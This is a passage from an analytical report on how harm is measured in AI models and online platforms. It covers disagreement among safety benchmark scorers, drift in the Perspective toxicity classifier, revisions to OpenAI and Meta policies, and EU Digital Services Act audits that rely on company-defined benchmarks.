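This adjustment is attractive for an auditor who has to use a company's classifier but doesn't trust it. If the classifier is too lenient, it will understate the rate of harm by about the same amount in the sample as in everything else, and the adjustment will remove the error. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in the company's favour. This only holds if the sample is random and the human labels are right.

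*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing number of papers that apply the method to AI evaluation. In the biology comparison, a refined version was the only approach Fiedler tried that correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. So the method can fail when the judge is very inaccurate and there are few labels.

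The auditor also needs new labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from using an automatic judge. A simple random sample also finds too few examples of rare harms. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, labeling 1,000 will find about one. Ameur and colleagues use a related method that lets people check some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as the auditor knows each case's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. In their partly simulated test with four AI agents, a correction that used a single set of error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points.

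None of these methods can fix bad human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) observes that an evaluator who treats fallible labels as the truth measures how well the judge agrees with the labellers. If the labellers use the company's definition of harm, even a statistically perfect correction will only give the rate of harm as the company defines it. Where experts disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians often did, there may be no single true rate.

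### Five benchmarks built from company policies

Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks that are all based on AI providers' usage policies, which makes them a good test of whether assessors who start from the same definitions get similar results. The researchers separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (its judge model, rubric and threshold) and scored every set of prompts with every scorer, giving 25 combinations.

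They tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B, three were versions altered to stop them refusing requests, and six were popular adaptations, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answer, so any disagreement between scorers on a set of prompts came from the scoring.

ForbiddenQuestions gave the most extreme result. Its own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated 12% to 45% of the same answers unsafe.

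| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A score of at least 4 out of 5 for violating policy | about 29% |
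| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Three of these scorers use the same judge model, but their rates range from 29% to 45%, so the rubric and the scale make a substantial difference even with the same judge. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave nearly every model a very high unsafe rate on the other benchmarks' prompts, which makes it almost useless for telling models apart. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the analyses that depended on distinguishing between models.

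Each model's unsafe rate varied more when the researchers changed the scorer and kept the prompts fixed than when they did the reverse. The median standard deviation was 0.155 (15.5 percentage points) across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. An auditor who writes careful new prompts but borrows a scorer may therefore have replaced the part that affects the measured rate less.

The evidence for that ranking is fairly weak. Swapping scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05) in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one. The researchers call it suggestive. The gap was also smaller for ordinary chat models than for altered or specialised ones, so the ranking may not hold for the commercial chatbots that most auditors care about. The finding that scorers disagree widely about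 the same answers doesn't depend on this test.

Strict scorers gave the most consistent results across sets of prompts. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with about 0.14 for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's. HarmEval's prompts produced the most disagreement among scorers. Its developers had used Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, to select highly toxic prompts, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell think this favoured offensive wording over requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer. If they are right, the choices built into Perspective affect a benchmark that doesn't use it for scoring.

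A scorer can be consistent without measuring harm accurately. JailbreakBench's scorer could be consistent because it always misses vague but harmful advice. The experiment included no human labels of harm, so it can't show which scorer was most accurate.

### Which conclusions survived

The safest and least safe models were easy to identify with every combination of prompts and scorer. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest of the 13, and two of the models altered to stop refusing always ranked among the four least safe. The order in the middle changed much more. One finance model moved across nine positions, while another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. Zhang found a similar pattern when changing only the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe of the six models, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording.

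An auditor can therefore be fairly confident about a large difference between models even with an imperfect scorer. But buyers and regulators are more likely to need help choosing between models of similar quality, and a single benchmark ranks those models least reliably.

Agreement also depended heavily on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models on the same harm, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models on different harms. If benchmarks measure distinct harms well, privacy rankings from two benchmarks should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and fraud.

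| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed this test, three of them by less than 0.01, so the passes are weak evidence. Privacy, political campaigning and hate failed by much larger margins. For these three harms, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the category named in the results.

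These correlations are uncertain too. With only 13 models, a single correlation of 0.29 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7, although averaging over several pairs of benchmarks removes some of the noise. The researchers also matched categories by their labels, and two benchmarks may have used the word "privacy" for quite different prompts, so the correlations are weaker evidence about the scorers. Even so, someone who reads that a model did well on "privacy" can't tell what that means without knowing which benchmark's definition applies.

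When the researchers read the cases with the most disagreement, they found many borderline answers. For example, a prompt might ask how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers counted any substantial explanation as harmful, while others counted only practical instructions. Scorers also disagreed about models that refused a request and then explained the subject anyway. A company's usage policy may forbid violating people's privacy without settling any of these cases, so each benchmark's makers have to decide them for themselves.

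Prompts can also stray from the policy they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which its makers had based on the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not appear to break any of those policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The benchmark's makers had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Much of what they counted as failure may have been ordinary help that the policy allows.

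Two auditors can therefore both start from a company's policy on political campaigning and still disagree about which of its models is safer. Readers can see from the cited policy where the category came from, but they would also need the prompts, the judge model, its exact instructions and the threshold to tell whether the two results are comparable.

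## What happens when the company changes its definitions or its classifier?

Two results may not be comparable even if they come from the same prompts, the same threshold and a classifier with the same name, because the company may have changed the classifier between the two tests. This is one form of construct drift, a change in what an instrument measures while its name stays the same. Construct drift can happen in four ways.

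| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the classifier | The name and the written definition | Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update |
| The company rewrites the definition | The name, or something close to it | Meta now allows some insults that it used to count as hate speech |
| People write or behave differently | The classifier and the definition | A new coded insult spreads after the classifier's training has ended |
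| Researchers use the tool for something else | The classifier and the definition | A study of political incivility uses a toxicity score |

An assessor needs to know which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. Reverting to an old version of a classifier undoes the effect of retraining, but makes matters worse if the company retrained the classifier to keep up with new slang.

Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, is the best-documented case, partly because Jigsaw, to its credit, published more about it than most companies do about their classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism of Perspective doesn't show that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

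### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after a surge in online harassment. The same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Platforms needed automated moderation, and academic research on detecting hate speech was still young. Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and the *New York Times* adopted a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. Hartmann and colleagues think these partnerships made Perspective credible before anyone had validated it. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day.

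Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques of the tool or its use, and the team sorted the other 223 by what the researchers did with it.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers or with labelled data | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in the social sciences | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

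In 140 of the 223 papers (63%), researchers used Perspective as a tool rather than testing it. Anything it missed or wrongly flagged carried over into those papers' findings or into models trained on the filtered text.

### Training labels that didn't match the definition

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are rude and 60 are likely to drive people away, with 40 in both groups. Only those 40 are toxic under the published definition, but the annotators could mark 120 as toxic.

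It is doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds led people to spend less time on them. The effect probably depends on the reader as well as the comment, since some people may leave because of an insult while others stay to watch the fight.

Because the definition was so loose, it was easy to apply the toxicity score to other concepts. Some researchers used it to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without acknowledging that these are different things. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's highest F1 score at any threshold, measured against human labels for incivility, was 0.33. A tool would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil.

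The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic, which no real forum resembles. Suppose a score of 0.8 means that a comment in that dataset has an 80% chance of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become 4 × 5/95, and the chance is only about 17%. If toxic comments rise to 10% of the total, the same score means a chance of about 31%. So the meaning of a score can change when a forum's users change, even if Jigsaw doesn't change the classifier.

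Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words of English, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. A chatbot response that was polite for a paragraph and then abusive could have received a low toxicity score.

Researchers found many biases in Perspective. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and missed hate that readers could recognise only with background knowledge. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

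Outsiders could measure these differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or how they worked. They couldn't tell, for example, whether the bias against a dialect came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text. The missing documentation also made it hard to predict which errors the next retraining would fix.

### The same sentences, rescored

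*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old text with Perspective. The text came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that many researchers use to test whether a language model will continue a text in a toxic way. Its makers chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

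| | Published scores (2020) | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences in the top quarter of the scale | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences in the bottom quarter | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts in the table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, even though none of the text had changed.

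The rescoring can't show which version was more accurate. The newer one may have stopped flagging harmless sentences like "I am a gay man", or it may have become too lenient. Either way, anyone who compared a model's 2023 score with a published score from 2020 was partly measuring the difference between two versions of Perspective.

This could make a new method for reducing toxicity look much better than it was. One such method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. This measure takes the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages those scores across prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. A researcher who reran UDDIA unchanged and compared the result with the published number could have appeared to cut toxicity by almost ten percentage points.

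Rescoring everything can also change the methods' ranking. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked worse after rescoring, and an older method called DAPT looked better.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University. HELM had been running for only about six months, but it had added models during that time and kept each one's original toxicity score. After the rescoring, the share of toxic output changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank even though their own scores hadn't changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

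The ranking was most stable at the top, where the least toxic models roughly kept their places. Many of those models came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked. That affiliation doesn't weaken the main finding, since anyone with the stored text could have repeated the rescoring.

Many researchers made a subtler mistake by scoring new continuations with the current version of Perspective but keeping the old labels for the prompts. Nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic would no longer count as toxic under the new version, and including these milder prompts lowers the measured rate of toxic text after toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially after toxic prompts.

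Jigsaw announced changes on a mailing list but told users it couldn't notify them of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop in UDDIA's score. Users couldn't stay on an old version, so even researchers who recorded the date they scored a text couldn't repeat the measurement later.

### One tool to label, filter and grade

Researchers used Perspective to filter training data and to grade the finished models. They also used its scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods that steer a model away from toxic text, and they graded models with benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. An error at one stage could therefore carry over to the next.

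Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences in African-American English and 5% of other harmless sentences. A developer who deletes everything it flags removes harmless sentences in the dialect at four times the rate of other harmless sentences. The model then has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and will probably understand it less well, but a toxicity score doesn't measure that. If the model also avoids the dialect, its score may even improve, because Perspective has less to flag by mistake.

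Retraining could interrupt this loop. If a developer filtered a model's training data with the 2020 version and graded the model with the 2023 version, the differences between the two might have exposed some of the old errors. But without version numbers, nobody could tell which errors the two versions shared. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. They show that researchers used Perspective at each stage, but not how much its errors grew from one stage to the next.

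### What closure does to old results

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped considering new access requests in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool.

After that date, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score by running the text again. Researchers will still be able to read the published rankings, but they won't be able to add a model released in 2027 because they can't score it on the same scale as earlier models. The closure will also prevent outsiders from repeating what Pozzobon and colleagues did, which was their main way to discover that Perspective had changed.

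Hartmann and colleagues have preserved part of the record by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The makers of a new classifier can run it on the same text and compare its scores with Perspective's. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the text, to respect privacy and the terms of the original datasets. Researchers have to get the text elsewhere, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The scores also come from a late version of Perspective, so they don't show how the 2020 version would have scored the same text.

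Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. This would solve much of the problem, because an assessor could score new text with each old version of Perspective and separate changes in the classifier from changes in the models being assessed.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

A company can also change the written definition, which is easier to notice if the text is public. In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that tracked four categories of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it in April 2025.

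| Tracked in December 2023 | April 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats | Only biological and chemical threats tracked; the others moved to a list for further research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list |
| Persuasion | Removed from both lists |

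OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't go through the five criteria one by one. Its main reason seems to be severity. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A persuasion campaign that swung an election could do enormous harm without clearly meeting either test.

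According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may be sensible ways to reduce the harm, but they don't measure a model's ability to persuade. An assessor who tested new models only for the risks OpenAI tracked would have stopped testing that ability. The assessor could still count the influence campaigns that OpenAI caught, but a model could become much more persuasive without that number rising, especially if it also helped the campaigns avoid detection.

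Two smaller changes would also have affected an assessor's records. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, so an assessor could no longer report that a risk had risen from one to the other. Fortune (2025) also reported that Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with further training). He was otherwise glad that the company had updated the framework.

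OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in part. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four risk categories. Unlike the other three, this category has no tiers describing how dangerous a model is. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. An assessor who followed the framework would report on manipulation without a threshold for what counts as a bad result.

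OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. The newer one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

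The April 2025 version was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to place a model in the highest category for cybersecurity risk. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has also rewritten the Model Spec, one of the places it had moved persuasion to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that much of the wording had changed but the philosophy and practice were similar. To follow OpenAI's position on persuasion since 2023, an assessor would therefore have to compare several versions of three documents.

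### Meta narrows hateful conduct

On 7 January 2025 Meta changed its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and renamed the category "hateful conduct". The rules govern users' posts, not AI output, but a researcher can use them to label either. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* includes a change log, so readers can compare the old and new wording. All the rules below concern attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation.

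| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" | Sentence deleted |
| Mental illness | "Mentally ill" and "insane" banned as insults | Such insults still banned in general, but allowed "when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Comparisons with objects | Banned, with "women as household objects" as an example | Most examples deleted |
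| Contempt | Phrases such as "I hate" and "I despise" banned | Only expressions suggesting that people cause sickness listed |
| Work | Calls to limit a group's access to jobs banned | Arguments for keeping women or men out of military, police and teaching jobs allowed |

A researcher who followed Meta's policy would have stopped counting a post that called gay people mentally ill for being gay, and might have stopped counting one that said "I hate" a religious group. The second case is less certain because Meta still promises, in the policy's introduction, to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust" aimed at protected groups. Two careful researchers could therefore follow different parts of the same document and get different totals.

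Deletions can also mislead, because a company may still ban the deleted content elsewhere in its policy, so an assessor has to read the whole new policy to find out what it no longer covers. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the versions of Meta's policy for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. The article lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the content that Meta had begun to allow, but Meta had only moved that example to another part of the policy, where it remains banned. It also lists "criminals" among the deleted bans, although Meta still forbids calling a protected group terrorists or murderers and treats allegations of "basic criminality" as a banned insult.

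Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was removing restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Whether people see the new definition as a correction or as permission to abuse others, a fall in "hateful conduct" after January 2025 could come entirely from the change of definition. Meta's policy still had the January 2025 wording in late November 2026.

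### How to change a definition without losing the series

Definitions and classifiers should still improve. A toxicity classifier that flags "I am a gay man" should be fixed, and one that is never updated to recognize new slurs would miss more hate every year. Assessors can work with changing tools if they have a way to tell how much of a change in the results comes from the tool.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set of texts and run the classifier on it every time they add a model. If the scores on the control set change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore all the earlier models. If they can't rescore a model, they should add a note that its score is out of date, or remove it. Rescoring requires the models' original output, so Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish it along with the date of scoring.

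The control set can be fairly small if its only purpose is to detect a change. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, even one different score means the classifier has changed. A judge model's scores can vary from run to run, so an assessor should first score the set several times with the same version to measure the normal variation. Including many borderline texts also helps, because a small change in the classifier will often affect their scores first. But the scores on such a set won't change by the same amount as scores on ordinary conversations.

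An assessor can measure how a new version of a classifier affects the reported rate of harm by scoring the same new material with both the old and new versions for a while. Suppose the old version flagged 6.0% of a chatbot's conversations in March, and a new version that the company releases in April flags 4.5%. The chatbot seems to have improved by a quarter. To find out how much of the drop comes from the new classifier, the assessor runs both versions on the same 10,000 conversations from April.

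| | New version flags | New version doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version flags** | 400 | 180 |
| **Old version doesn't flag** | 50 | 9,370 |

The old version flags 580 of these conversations, or 5.8%. So 0.2 points of the fall came from changes in the conversations and 1.3 points from the new classifier. To continue the series, the assessor can multiply earlier results by 450/580, or about 0.78, which turns March's 6.0% into 4.7%.

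Double scoring also helps explain the lower rate, because the two versions disagree about only 230 conversations, few enough for people to read. If 150 of the 180 conversations that only the old version flagged are harmless, the company has probably made the classifier more accurate. If most of them are harmful, the classifier has become more lenient, and the assessor should report that alongside the lower rate.

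The multiplication assumes that the two versions would differ by the same proportion at other times, which is often untrue when a company removes something from a definition. Suppose 1,000 posts per million are hateful under the old definition, and 100 of them call gay people mentally ill. The new definition excludes those 100, leaving 900. A year later, posts calling gay people mentally ill have tripled to 300 per million and nothing else has changed. The count would be 1,200 under the old definition but is still 900 under the new one. Dividing 900 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 1,000 for the old definition, which misses the increase because the new count leaves those posts out.

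When a company changes or removes a harm category, the assessor should also keep counting under the old definition for as long as people care about the harm. This is easy with Meta's policy because the old wording is public and people can still apply it. The assessor can also keep measuring persuasion, the category OpenAI removed, if it has its own tests and doesn't need OpenAI's permission to run them.

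If a classifier runs only on the company's computers, double scoring is possible only while the company keeps the old version available. Perspective's users never had that option. Hartmann and colleagues point out a similar weakness in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which users can call by a name that always refers to the latest model. An assessor can save a copy of a downloadable classifier, and should save both the judge model and the prompt if the classifier consists of both. Some figures can be produced only by the company, such as OpenAI's estimates of distress, which OpenAI warned might not be comparable over time. Whenever the company changes its method for producing such figures, it could publish results from both methods for the same week.

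An assessor can't detect changes in language with a fixed set of texts. A classifier that hasn't changed will always give a set from 2020 the same scores, even if it misses most of the insults people have invented since. The assessor also needs people to label a new random sample from time to time. If the classifier catches 80% of the harmful texts in the old set but only 60% in the new sample, language or behaviour has probably changed since the classifier was trained. The raters' standards may have changed too, so they should relabel some of the old texts without seeing the original labels. If they now consider fewer of those texts harmful, part of the change came from the raters.

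## What happens when the law lets the assessed company supply the definitions?

Assessors who dislike a company's definition of a harm can usually write their own. Auditors of Europe's largest online platforms have less freedom under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, because EU rules direct them to base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Three rounds of published reports show what these auditors do with a company's definitions. The audits have so far covered social networks, shops and search engines rather than chatbots. OpenAI will soon have to commission one too.

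### How a company's benchmark becomes the auditor's

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must identify and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to children and to people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

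Article 37 of the Act also requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Many of the Act's duties depend on words it doesn't define. For example, a platform must handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. An auditor can't test either duty without deciding how many hours count as timely or how many posts count as frequent.

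The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give the auditor, before the audit begins, the benchmarks it uses "to assert or monitor compliance". The auditor must then define the audit criteria on the basis of that information. The company may not influence the auditor's choice of tests, samples or conclusions. For example, the auditor independently decides how to check whether a platform answers complaints within three days, but the platform may have set that deadline itself.

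An auditor can also criticise a company's own benchmark, but if the company meets it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which is still a finding of compliance. A company with a lenient benchmark could therefore pass, with a note suggesting a stricter one.

The rules leave auditors some room to question what a company gives them. Auditors must get more evidence when they have reasonable doubts about the company's information, and they must assess whether its measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself, and that the delegated regulation only requires them to use metrics compatible with the company's. This seems the better reading, since the delegated regulation supplements the Act and can't replace it. But an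 auditor who wants to avoid an argument with a client can easily read the regulation the other way.

The audit firms had asked for something like this. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) describes 44 responses to a public consultation on the draft. Auditors said that it would be hard to set criteria independently without benchmarks from the companies or anyone else, and that the results might not be comparable. Some respondents proposed that third parties set the criteria instead, possibly through formal standards.

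Deloitte, which audits LinkedIn under the Act, told clients that the final rules had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's. It added that the kind of remark an auditor might make about a benchmark "can be explored" between management and its chosen auditor. Such discussions seem at odds with the ban on companies influencing an auditor's conclusions.

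### Management's definition

The first audit reports, on 19 services, came out at the end of 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited five of the eight social media platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. For Facebook, EY generally copied the text of each duty into its report as the audit criterion. Where Facebook's owner, Meta, had defined an unclear term, EY added Meta's wording as "Management's definition".

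Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel couldn't find anywhere in the report that EY substantively interpreted the Act or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

| What the Act requires | Facebook's benchmark |
|---|---|
| Handle complaints in a "timely" manner | 72 hours |
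| Suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content | Seven infringements in a year, followed by a 24-hour block |
| Not use profiling to target adverts at users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | The age that the user has stated |
| Make the choice of recommender system "directly and easily accessible" | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" |
| Decide on reports from trusted flaggers "without undue delay" | None |

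Holznagel calls the benchmark of seven infringements "surprisingly infringer-friendly". Suppose 1,000 users each post clearly illegal content at least three times in a year, and 300 of them do so at least seven times. If Facebook blocks all 300, it has fully complied with its own rule, but if "frequently" means three times, it has blocked fewer than a third of the users it should have. More testing wouldn't reveal this, because the auditor would still be checking for blocks after the seventh infringement.

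The 72-hour benchmark is easier to defend because it is specific enough to check, and three days is not obviously too long to reconsider a decision to remove a post. But it may be too long for a user who is wrongly suspended the day before an election, so the right limit probably depends on the kind of complaint.

Meta's definition of a minor is the closest parallel to a problem in AI assessment. Meta's benchmark counts a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 as an adult, however strongly the child's behaviour suggests otherwise. An audit based on this benchmark can show that Meta applies its rule to the ages people enter, but not how many children the rule misses. Meta has a reasonable defence, because Article 28 doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to identify minors. Meta had also stopped showing any adverts to users it identified as minors, which goes further than the Act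 requires.

An auditor who doesn't interpret a duty may also overlook a possible breach. The Act gives users the right to a version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling. According to campaign groups cited by Holznagel, Facebook and Instagram offered this option but didn't save the user's choice. EY didn't mention this as a problem. An auditor who had first asked what a real choice requires would probably have checked whether the setting was still on after closing and reopening the app.

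### What auditors did when the regulator might disagree

EY skipped 14 of the duties for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating Meta and EY thought it might have significant evidence that Meta was not complying. KPMG left out several duties for TikTok for similar reasons.

Holznagel finds no support in the Act for leaving these gaps. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so a lack of access doesn't explain them. The gaps were in the duties where an independent view would have been most useful.

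The same firms had relied on the companies' definitions elsewhere. But where the Commission might have had a different standard, the firms reached no conclusion, although they could have compared the two standards or developed their own. They therefore accepted a company's benchmark as a basis for a positive conclusion only as long as nobody with authority had openly questioned the result.

FTI Consulting took a different approach in its 2024 audit of X, assessing the company's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating it. FTI reported that it had "not seen evidence" that X had carried out its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". It also used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear enough, and disclosed its benchmark.

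FTI's audit also fell short as independent measurement. FTI didn't explicitly set out its criteria for each duty, and Chapman (2025) notes in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that it couldn't carry out the substantive testing it had planned on X's recommender systems because the necessary resources weren't available. FTI found many more problems than the other auditors, but X may have complied less. Still, FTI's report shows that an auditor could use its own judgement under the same rules.

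### Four reports and three duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compares more systematically how auditors checked three kinds of duty in the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team recorded the auditors' methods, evidence, definitions and conclusions for each platform and duty.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
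|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could find and change the settings | Couldn't establish whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| Don't target adverts at minors through profiling | Stated that YouTube classified ages with "reasonable accuracy", without giving figures | Used the age that the user had stated | Reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's investigation |
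| Don't target adverts using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Checked that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

Any of these checks could miss a breach that another would find. A keyword filter may catch an advertiser who types "depression" but not one who targets people whose browsing suggests depression. Solarova and colleagues conclude that differences between the audits may reflect the choice of metric rather than differences in compliance. Similarly, two scorers on an AI benchmark can give very different rates of harm for the same answers.

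The researchers also found that TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted the limits of their evidence, while YouTube's gave positive ones for claims without published figures. If this pattern is general, it gives companies a reason to prefer an auditor who is less candid about uncertainty. But the sample is small, covering only two audit firms and four of the eight social media platforms audited that year, and the researchers could read only the public versions of the reports. They also couldn't rerun the audits with different metrics, so they can't show that any particular conclusion would have changed.

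Chapman found similar differences in how companies defined the same words. The Act requires platforms to make the choice between recommender systems "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest's definition required a pop-up where the recommendations appear, with access in one click. Snap's required only that the tools be available to all users. A setting five menus deep could meet Snap's definition but not Pinterest's, so positive conclusions on this duty for both companies would not mean that they had passed the same test.

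### The second round

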